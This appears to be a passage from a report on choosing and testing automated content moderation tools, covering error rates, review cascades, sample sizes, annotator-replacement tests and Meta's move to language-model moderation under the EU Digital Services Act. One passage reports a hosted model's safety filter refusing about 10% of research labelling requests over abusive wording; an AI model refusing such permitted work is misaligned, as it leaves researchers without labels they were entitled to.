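Wu and Resnick write that researchers could assume that a text with a given score is as likely to be positive as before, instead of assuming that the error rates stay the same. Suppose 10% of last year's texts appealed to loyalty, and DeBERTa flagged 25.4% of all texts last year and 30% this year. If the error rates are stable, the true share has risen to 17.5%. But if the same proportions of flagged and unflagged texts are positive as last year, it has risen only to 11.3%. We can't determine which assumption is right from the counts alone.

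Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that the usual correction, which assumes stable error rates, works for moral language. That assumption is most plausible when the label comes first and produces the words, as when someone who likes a product writes a favourable review. In the moral foundations corpora, annotators read the words first and then chose the label. A change of topic can then change the mix of easy and hard cases, and so the error rates. The proportion of positive texts at each score may change as well, so it is safest to measure the error rates again on the new texts.

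A more accurate classifier makes the choice of assumption matter less. Wu and Resnick used Google's Perspective to score comments on news topics in 2022 for toxicity, and applied several estimation methods. The estimates for each platform varied by method, but they were consistently higher for YouTube (12.9% of comments) than for Twitter (9.4%) or Reddit (7.8%).

### What human reviewers see

Skórski and Landowska want mandatory human oversight wherever general models do moral analysis. In practice, this often means people check the texts a tool has flagged. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts appeal to loyalty. With the error rates above, DeBERTa flags 200 texts, including 8 of those 10, and the reviewers never see the other 2.

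Reviewers read about 25 texts for each real case. On a platform with a million posts a day, they would have 200,000 to read, which would take nearly 1,700 hours a day at 30 seconds each. They would also miss some real cases, as the annotators did.

Human review of flagged texts can prevent many of the harms of false alarms if the platform waits for the reviewer before acting. It doesn't catch misses, which are Skórski and Landowska's main complaint. To find those, someone has to read the unflagged texts, and only about one in 400 of the texts DeBERTa leaves unflagged would be a real case. Sonnet 4 would flag just 104 texts for review, but these would include only about 5 of the 10 real cases.

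Reviewers' time goes further if they read only the texts on which the tool is unsure. As *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out, traditional cost-sensitive methods force a decision on every case. We can add a third option by giving review its own cost, C_R. If the reviewer always gets the right answer, review is the cheapest option when p is between

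C_R ÷ C_FN and 1 − C_R ÷ C_FP

For example, suppose a platform considers a missed threat as bad as having a person review 50 posts, and a wrongly removed post as bad as 10 reviews. It should leave up posts with less than a 2% probability of being a threat, remove those above 90% and have a person read the rest. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, the tool may score a threat below 2% or a harmless post above 90%, and nobody will check those posts.

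### Putting a cheap tool in front

In a cascade, a cheap tool looks at every text and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more expensive judge, which may be a language model or a person. DoorDash's chat filter is a well-documented case. Pereira (2025), in an earlier article titled *SafeChat*, describes how the company built it:

1. At first, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest, and only 0.2% of messages reached a slower, more precise one.
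2. After several months, the company had about 10 million data points, which it used to train its own classifier.
3. That classifier replaced the first two layers and now handles 99.8% of messages by itself. The precise language model scores the rest.
4. Human safety agents review severe or repeated offences and can suspend or ban a user.

DoorDash handles more than 4 million chat messages a day, so 0.2% would be about 8,000. In the later talk, Pereira says only that less than 10% reach the language model. Most messages take less than 0.3 seconds to check, but a suspicious one can take up to three seconds.

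DoorDash reports that safety incidents of low and medium severity fell by half after the launch. This figure is more useful than an accuracy score because it measures what happened to people. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and DoorDash hasn't published how many unsafe messages each layer misses.

Complaints revealed some of those misses. The classifier kept clearing unsafe messages that contained abbreviations, so they got through even though the language model might have understood them. Pereira had to collect examples and retrain the classifier, which was in its ninth version by the time of the talk.

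A later stage can remove false alarms, but it can't restore cases that an earlier stage has cleared, and it also misses some cases itself. Bloom and colleagues had GPT-4o mini pick out the genuine, current, first-person suicide-related messages from those the word list had flagged, and it caught 65% of them. If the word list catches these messages as often as other suicide-related ones (86%), the two stages together catch about 56% (0.86 × 0.65). Only a third of the messages GPT-4o mini picked were correct.

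The same cascade was useful for comparing groups, even though it is too unreliable for deciding whether an individual teenager needs urgent help. In one group, teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had 1.33 times the odds of a flagged entry with the word list alone, and 2.70 times with both stages.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok has used for video. The first stage compares new videos with a bank of known high-risk ones and filters out 97.5% of the traffic. A 7-billion-parameter language model with added vision then judges the rest. Without training on moderation labels, the model did slightly worse than an ordinary video classifier (a best F1 of 0.31 against 0.37). Fine-tuning raised its F1 to 0.61. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased moderation actions by 41% and precision by 19%.

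The researchers acknowledge that the first stage may still miss violations. They couldn't estimate how many from their main test set, because they drew its 50,000 videos from those the first stage had passed to the language model. They would also need people to label a random sample of the discarded videos.

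## How should the candidate tools be compared before one is chosen?

Published comparisons can narrow the choice to a few tools, but they can't settle it, because the results depend so much on the texts, the labels and the threshold. Users have to test the candidates on their own material. Suppose an online forum wants software to pick out abusive posts for its moderators to read, and is choosing between a prompted general model and a fine-tuned classifier. A sound test would go like this:

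1. Write down what will happen to a flagged post, and how many false alarms the forum would accept to catch one more abusive post.
2. Draw recent posts at random from the forum itself.
3. Write the labelling rule, including how many annotators must mark a post before it counts as abusive, and have at least three people apply it independently.
4. Split the labelled posts into two sets. Use the first to choose prompts and thresholds, and don't touch the second.
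5. Set the thresholds so that the tools raise false alarms at the same rate, then run each tool once on the second set.
6. Report misses and false alarms for each kind of abuse, each language and each group of people, as well as overall.

A team that sees the results before setting the labelling rule and costs may choose whichever ones favour the tool it already likes.

The posts in the second set should also be newer than those in the first. Meher divided the data on terrorist attacks this way because researchers want to code new events. A random split can put posts from the same argument in both sets, which makes the test too easy.

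If the prompted model only answers yes or no, the forum can carry out step 5 by measuring that model's false alarm rate on the first set, then choosing the classifier threshold that gives the same rate. For example, if the model wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts, the threshold should be set so that the classifier also wrongly flags 8%. The two tools' rates will differ slightly on the second set, so the report should include both.

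### How many posts does the test need?

Only the abusive posts tell us anything about the miss rate. If a tool misses a share m of them, the number needed to estimate m to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ e²

To estimate a miss rate near 20% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the forum needs about 246 abusive posts (3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025). If one post in ten is abusive, it has to label about 2,460 randomly chosen posts to find them.

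| Abusive posts in the test | Margin around a 20% miss rate | Random posts to label at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 250 | 2,500 |
| 62 | ±10 points | 620 | 6,200 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 683 | ±3 points | 6,830 | 68,300 |

False alarm rates are easier to measure because harmless posts are plentiful. The 2,460 posts would include about 2,214 harmless ones, enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 8% to within about one percentage point.

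The formula fails when a tool makes no mistakes. If a tool catches all 100 abusive posts in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a tool that misses 3% of abusive posts would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The true miss rate could therefore be nearly 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of abusive posts in the test, so a tool would have to catch 300 out of 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

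### Comparing two tools post by post

Fewer posts are needed to tell which of two tools is better, as long as both label the same ones. Suppose the 246 abusive posts come out like this:

| | Classifier catches it | Classifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| General model catches it | 187 | 10 |
| General model misses it | 25 | 24 |

The general model misses 49 posts (20%) and the classifier misses 34 (14%). If the tools had labelled two separate samples, the margin of error on this 6-point gap would be almost 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

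The classifier and the general model did equally well on 211 of the harmful posts, so those posts can't show which tool is better. Of the other 35, the classifier caught 25 and the general model caught 10. If the tools were equally good, each of those 35 posts would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. This paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, gives fairly good evidence that the classifier misses fewer harmful posts. The same method works for false alarms on the harmless posts.

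### Finding enough rare cases

Most teams cannot label 24,600 posts. They can label a smaller sample that includes a larger share of the suspicious-looking posts than of the rest, provided they know each post's chance of selection and correct for it.

Suppose the forum has 100,000 posts, and a simple word list marks 5,000 of them as suspicious. The annotators label 1,000 of the marked posts and 1,000 of the unmarked ones.

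| | Suspicious pile | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Posts labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts that each labelled post represents | 5 | 95 |
| Abusive posts found | 300 | 5 |
| Of these, missed by the tool | 30 | 4 |

The tool missed 34 of the 305 abusive posts, or 11%, but this figure is far too flattering. Most of those posts contain obvious words, and the sample has far more of them than the forum does. Counting each post as many times as it represents gives

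(30 × 5 + 4 × 95) ÷ (300 × 5 + 5 × 95) = 530 ÷ 1,975 ≈ 27%

The weighted estimate removes the bias, but it depends heavily on five posts. If the tool had caught one more of them, the estimate would have been 22%. The forum should therefore label more posts from the large pile, even though the work is dull and finds little. The false alarm rate needs the same weighting.

### Results by category and group

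A tool with a good overall score can still do badly on a particular category. Of Meher's two encoders, ConfliBERT identified the attack type correctly 32,438 times and Confli-mBERT 32,173 times, a difference of less than 1%. But ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154 hijackings, while Confli-mBERT found only 40. The choice of encoder therefore matters much more for a study of hijackings than for a count of bombings.

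Separate results for each group require a large enough sample of posts about that group. If only 25 of the abusive posts target Muslims, the miss rate for that group has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A team that compares 20 groups should also expect about one to look significantly worse by chance. It's better to choose the two or three groups most at risk beforehand and collect enough posts about them.

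### What a public benchmark can't show

Public test texts, and sometimes their labels, may have been in a general model's training data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, acknowledge this risk for two popular datasets in their experiments. They also used less familiar datasets, including one available only on request.

A model trained on a benchmark's answers will do better on that benchmark than on new posts. This contamination could explain some of the comparisons that general models won, but not their poor results on the moral foundations corpora, since it would have raised those scores. A general model's high score on an old public dataset is therefore less trustworthy than a low one.

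Classifiers can have a similar problem if copies of the same post end up in the training and test sets, because they are then tested on posts they were trained on. Edman and colleagues removed 25,147 duplicate examples, nearly 4% of the total, from their 36 pooled hate speech datasets. Testing a tool on posts written after its training data ends largely avoids both problems.

Even a clean benchmark measures performance on someone else's texts and labels. In Edman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini scored 89.7 out of 100 at recognising offensive tweets in one dataset and 70.9 at recognising misogynistic ones in another. Neither score predicts how well the model would do on posts from a gaming forum, labelled according to that forum's rules.

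### Refusals count as answers

A general model may refuse to label a post, or a filter in front of it may block the request. *Beyond Human Judgment* reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter texts in extra experiments, citing abusive or sexual language. One of the rejected tweets called Black protesters "thugs" and demanded that they be locked up. (For the models in the study's main results, content moderation affected less than 1% of the texts.)

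The rejected posts are often the ones the user most wants to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive. The filter rejects 100 posts, 40 of them abusive, and the model catches 54 of the other 60 abusive posts. If the researchers drop the rejected posts from the test, they will report a miss rate of 10%. But if the forum treats rejected posts as unflagged, it will miss 46% of the abuse. If it sends them to moderators, it will miss only 6%, but the moderators will have 60 more harmless posts to read.

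Each of these policies creates a different tool with different error rates. Before the test, the forum should decide how to handle refusals and replies that don't fit the requested format. It should then score the tool accordingly and report how many of each there were.

### When the tool changes

A company that hosts a model can update it, adjust its safety filter or retire it, and the user may not notice. Asking for a dated version helps if the provider offers one, but the filter may still change.

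An inexpensive way to check whether the tool has changed is to run the same 500 or so posts through it every month. The forum should first run them twice on the same day, because some models give different answers to the same question. If 2% of the answers differ between those two runs and 9% differ a month later, something has probably changed. The new answers aren't necessarily worse, but the forum should repeat the original test because its results no longer apply to the tool.

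The forum should also retest the tool after changing the prompt, the threshold or the moderation policy. A model that runs on the forum's own computers won't change by itself, but people will invent new insults, so the test posts need replacing from time to time.

### Can a model replace the annotators?

A researcher with 50,000 texts may mainly want to know whether a model is good enough to label them instead of people. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to answer this. At least three people label a sample, usually of 50 to 100 texts, and so does the model. The test then works as follows:

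1. Set one annotator aside. For each text, see whether the model or this annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
2. Work out the share of texts on which the model succeeded, and the share on which the annotator did.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
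4. Check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

In a test of six models from 2024 on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. One dataset covered how news articles framed climate change, including whether they framed it morally. Five of the six models passed on that dataset with a simple prompt.

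The basic version has a serious flaw for rare labels, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 5 of 100 texts appeal to loyalty and all three annotators label every text correctly. A tool that always answers "no" ties on 95 texts and loses on five, so its share is 0.95. Each annotator's share is 1.00, or 0.85 after the allowance for trained workers, so the tool passes without finding any appeals to loyalty. Calderon and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to texts with a rare label. In this example, the tool's share would drop to 0.50 and it would fail.

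The test also favours majority labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model would get a perfect score if it always gave the majority's answer. Someone who wants inclusive labels should therefore adapt the test, for example by giving more weight to texts that only one annotator flagged. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate speech annotation, this annotator often belongs to an underrepresented group.

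Each annotator should label at least 30 texts, but crowd workers often stop after a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by treating the annotators as a pool. The method repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if we can be 95% confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, so a tool that always answers "no" would fail the loyalty example, with agreement dropping from 1 to about 0.48.

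Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with the default prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each model and dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No model passed on Measuring Hate Speech with the default prompt. About 100 texts were often enough to reach a decision.

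A model can pass overall and still fail for one demographic group. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but when Omar and colleagues compared them separately with each of 13 demographic groups of annotators, three failed for the Latinx group. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, passed for every group.

They advise against relying on a passing result when agreement among the human annotators is below 0.2 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), because the labels may then contain little for a model to match. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model and the annotators share.

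Neither test shows which tool is best. The tests need only one label per text, so they also work on a fine-tuned classifier, but both tools might pass even if one misses far more abuse than the other.

### How the choice of model can change a study's conclusion

A tool can label most texts correctly and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science and 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels, then with labels from 18 models under several prompts.

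Conclusions based on the models' labels differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest, averaged over hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

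Accurate labels reduced the risk but didn't remove it. When the task was to decide whether tweets were relevant to a topic, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.96 still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. This can happen when the errors are uneven. If a model misses more appeals to loyalty in left-wing posts than in right-wing ones, the results will show a political difference that isn't there, even if the model makes few errors overall.

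A dishonest researcher could exploit this by trying models and prompts until one gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", and use the same term when it happens by accident. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Using only the seven best models lowered the figure to 70%.

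These rates probably overstate the danger to a careful study with a large effect. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the usual significance threshold, where a few changed labels can determine whether it is significant. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts by a keyword, which isn't how most researchers form hypotheses. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. But Baumann and colleagues removed the texts that annotators disagreed about, so ordinary data may be harder to label.

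They recommend choosing the model, prompt and settings before looking at the results, registering that choice publicly, and reporting every combination tried. Repeating the analysis with a second model is cheap, and readers should know if the conclusion changes.

Even a small number of human labels is useful. With 100 human labels and no model, researchers reported a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they added uncorrected model labels. But a sample of 100 will miss many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also prevented most false findings, but they increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. One of these methods, design-based supervised learning, works with uneven samples like the forum's two piles, as long as every text had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

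### Which tool suits which user?

Meher bases the choice on how common the categories are, how much error the analysis can tolerate, and what computing power and staff are available. For the uses in this report, the stability of the rules and the privacy of the texts also matter.

| Situation | Tool to try first |
|---|---|
| Few or no labelled texts | Prompted general model |
| Several thousand labelled texts from the same source, with stable rules | Fine-tuned encoder |
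| Rules that change every few weeks | Prompted general model |
| Millions of texts a day | Fine-tuned encoder, perhaps with a general model for doubtful cases |
| Texts that must stay on the user's own computers | Fine-tuned encoder or a downloadable general model |

Labelled data usually matters most in choosing a tool, followed by how often the rules change. If a forum decides to allow insults aimed at politicians, a classifier must be retrained on relabelled examples, while a prompted model needs only an edited instruction and a retest.

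Training costs less than many people expect, and often less than labeling the data. Meher fine-tuned Confli-mBERT in about four hours on one graphics processor. Edman and colleagues needed about a day to train their 4-billion-parameter language model and four days for the 32-billion version.

Speed matters when there are many texts to analyze. At the speeds Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured for parliamentary speeches, one encoder would process a million texts in less than six hours, while GPT-5 would take more than 1,500 hours if it handled them one at a time. A provider can shorten that time by processing many texts at once, but the user still pays for each text.

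Privacy can rule out a hosted model. A school may not be allowed to send pupils' messages to an outside company, or may not want to. A downloadable general model avoids this problem and doesn't need thousands of labelled messages. The school still needs some labels to test it, so a few staff members would have to read private messages, and the school should decide beforehand who may read them.

These considerations can conflict. A helpline might have private messages, few labels and changing rules. A downloadable general model fits all three, but may miss more than a larger hosted one. The helpline can test the downloadable model on its own messages to find out how much more, then decide whether any tool it is allowed to use is good enough.

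### What can a small team afford?

The full test is too much work for a small team at a volunteer-run forum. Three people who each spend 30 seconds per post on 2,460 posts need more than 60 hours in total, or more than 600 hours at 1% prevalence. A provider may also replace the model before they finish.

A team can compare two tools with a much smaller test by labeling only the posts on which the tools disagree, because the others add equally to both tools' errors. Suppose the tools disagree on 80 of 1,000 random posts. The classifier alone flags 50 of these, 20 of them abusive, and the general model alone flags 30, 5 of them abusive. The classifier catches 15 more abusive posts and raises 5 more false alarms. The annotators shouldn't know which tool flagged which post.

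This doesn't show how much both tools miss. To get some idea, the team can label 200 random posts that the chosen tool didn't flag. Suppose the tool flags 10% of posts and the moderators find that half of these are abusive. If none of the 200 unflagged posts is abusive, then probably less than 1.5% of all unflagged posts are, and the tool probably misses at most about 21% of all abuse. This limit is loose, but it's enough to make it unlikely that the tool misses half of all abuse.

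Together these checks involve 280 posts, or a total of about seven hours of work split among three people. They can't show whether the tool treats each group fairly, and they leave a lot of uncertainty about very rare content such as threats. A team that can't do more testing should have a person read each flagged post before anything happens to its writer.

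## What evidence do platforms publish, and what do the rules require?

A large platform can afford much better tests than a volunteer-run forum, but outsiders see only the results the platform publishes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of its human reviewers' work to language models and has published some figures on how well they do.

### Meta's figures and its staff's complaints

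Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that these tools use large language models. Meta says that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60%. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. People still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

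heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June, when language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company expected them to handle 90% of tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. Some insiders complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

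In November, Meta employees told the Guardian much the same, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described systems that miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users found it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal.

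The employees gave no error rates, and they may judge the replacement harshly because their colleagues are losing their jobs. But they also see failures that don't show up in an average. Meta chose which test results to release.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on English posts and 10 on posts in other languages. If language models reviewing the same posts make 72 mistakes in English and 15 in other languages, the total falls by 13%, to 87, even though mistakes outside English rise by half.

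### What would an outsider need to know?

To judge Meta's claim, an outsider would need at least the following:

- what Meta counts as a mistake
- who labelled the test posts, and how they settled disagreements
- the miss rate and false alarm rate for each language and policy area
- how common violations were in the test, and how common they are on the platform

Meta says the systems make fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content". "Mistakes" here could mean only wrongful removals, in which case the 13% doesn't measure missed violations. If it also includes missed violations, the 13% and the 10% partly describe the same improvement.

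If the human reviewers judged the same posts as the models, the 10% figure means that they found at most 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%, of the violations, and so missed at least 9%. By the same reasoning, they missed at least half of the adult sexual solicitation. But the models' own miss rate could be almost anything. The models caught 88% of violations if the reviewers caught 80%, but only 44% if the reviewers caught 40%. The reviewers' minimum miss rates don't hold if the models searched posts that nobody had sent to a reviewer.

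According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Each model must also meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but Meta doesn't say what they are. Experienced reviewers are a sensible standard for a company that enforces its own rules. Still, an outsider can't tell how often the reviewers disagreed with one another, or whether the test left out the posts they disagreed on, as several academic tests did.

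heise online adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. That makes them specialised classifiers, at least in part. Their success would therefore not show that a smaller platform could do as well by writing a prompt.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report publicly on their moderation. Under Article 15(1)(e), a platform that uses automated tools must describe them, their purposes and any safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms report twice a year and all others once, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Article 42 also requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The breakdown could help someone check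 a complaint about moderation in Polish, but not in Arabic or Swahili.

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use the standard template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The template has a section for automated tools and their accuracy.

The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that each platform could choose its own test data and the measure that makes its results look best. For example, tools that flag very little score well on plain accuracy because violations are rare.

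They argue that the law should instead be read as requiring precision and recall. Wrongly removing a post interferes with freedom of expression, while missing a hateful post fails the people protected by the right to non-discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains both rights, so a platform's report should show how it treats each. An F1 score alone would not show whether the platform removes too much or too little.

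This is a scholarly interpretation, and regulators don't have to follow it. Measuring recall is expensive when violations are rare, and the Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so Wei and colleagues look for a cheaper method. They recommend dividing the posts into groups with a classifier and sampling from each, much as the forum in the last section did with its two piles.

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy information that platforms have published so far under the Digital Services Act "essentially meaningless". Most of the Act's other reporting requirements ask for counts, such as the number of removals and appeals. Davy traces these to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The final list in the law looks very similar to what companies were already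 publishing.

### Can misses be estimated from the reports?

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives example counts from January to June 2025, before the March 2026 announcement. The percentages below are calculated from its figures, which leave out adverts and Marketplace listings.

| Removed from Facebook in the EU | Items | Removed by automated means |
|---|---|---|
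| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All violations, including others | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Automation handled most of the moderation overall, but a much smaller share for threats and harassment, where context matters more. The counts don't show how many threats Facebook missed, or whether a change is good or bad. Hate speech removals, for example, can rise because users post more hate speech, detection improves, or false alarms increase.

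Davy gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were probably wrong. Nobody can work out how many from the appeals data, because many people never appeal.

Meta has since filled part of this gap by publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

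Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label a sample of the content that Meta acted on, with a third person deciding if two of them disagree. This is real evidence about false alarms, and it suggests that roughly one removal in 11 or 12 is a mistake. But the figure is a global average that combines decisions by people, older software and language models. It doesn't show whether language models caused Instagram's improvement, and it could easily hide a weak result in one language.

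Precision also can't show how many violating posts Meta missed, because the sample contains only posts that Meta acted on. The "proactive rate" for hateful conduct in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* can't show this either, because it is the share of removed content that Meta found before anyone reported it. If a platform removes 100 hateful posts and finds 95 of them itself, its proactive rate is 95%, even if another 900 stay up.

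Prevalence looks more promising. Wei and colleagues point out that multiplying prevalence by the number of posts gives the total number of violations, and that dividing the violations removed by this total gives recall. But Meta measures prevalence by sampling views rather than posts, so a post with a million views counts far more than one with ten.

Suppose a platform correctly removes 1 million posts before anyone sees them. Users view posts 10 billion times, and 8 million of those views (0.08%) are of violating posts that the platform missed. If each missed post had 10 views, the platform missed 800,000 posts, or 44% of all violations. If each had 1,000 views, it missed only 8,000, or less than 1%. The published figures would be the same in both cases, so they don't show what share of violations the platform missed.

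Prevalence can still show a trend. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models closing gaps in enforcement. This is probably the best public sign that the models reduce missed violations.

The reported fall on Facebook would be stronger evidence if Meta had kept its measuring method fixed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports an apparent rise in prevalence on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, that came from changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. It also announces that Meta's next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, and the fall on Facebook appeared in the next report. If the model that measures prevalence has the same blind spots as the one that enforces the rules, the posts they both miss won't be counted.

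User disputes provide some evidence from outside the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, hears users' disputes with six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. This figure doesn't measure how much hate speech the platforms miss, because users choose which decisions to dispute, and posts that nobody reports never reach the centre.

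In the Act's first two years, platforms themselves overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). The same caution applies to this figure, because the error rate among uncontested decisions may well be lower.

### The Oversight Board's project

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages the older tools handled badly. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

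On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a research project on the use of language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board promises a report with guidance for the whole industry and asks the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how to test and audit them. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential, so its report may not include the error rates that outsiders lack. The Board doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December.

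In a public submission, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text on it reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A tool that analyzes only the words would find nothing hateful. CyberWell also asks whether models can find violations in usernames and audio, and whether platforms treat accounts with large followings as strictly as others. Its examples don't measure how often Meta's system fails, but a good test would have to include such cases because an average over ordinary posts could hide them.

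### Why do platforms hold back the details?

To choose a tool well, a platform needs misses and false alarms measured on the same posts, against labels assigned under known rules. Meta's public evidence gives a fair idea of its overall false alarms but very little about its misses. It also mostly compares language models with human reviewers. The 13% figure would be almost no help to another platform choosing between a prompted model and a fine-tuned classifier.

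Platforms have some reasons for publishing so little. In 2019, a group of experts that Facebook had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures. This is true, since a miss rate can change enormously with the labelling rule. But ambiguous cases complicate precision just as much, and Meta now publishes precision, so it could publish a miss rate with the same kind of caveats.

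Cost is a better reason for a small platform than for Meta, which already pays people to label samples for precision and prevalence.

Evasion is a more serious concern. Meta describes drug sellers and scammers as constantly changing their tactics, and if Meta published a table showing that it missed, say, 40% of drug adverts in one language, sellers would know where to post. This is a good reason to keep prompts, thresholds and some detailed error rates secret, but not to withhold how Meta defines a mistake or how it chose its test posts, which would be of little use to a scammer.

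Bad publicity may also matter. Davy cites leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers, a figure it had never meant to publish. Meta said the documents gave a selective view.

Outsiders can check sensitive figures without making them public. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. Researchers could use this data to label a random sample of posts that Meta left up and estimate how many violations Meta missed, including in the languages its staff complained about. Such requests have only recently become possible, and Davy expects it will be some time before anyone knows how much researchers can learn from them.
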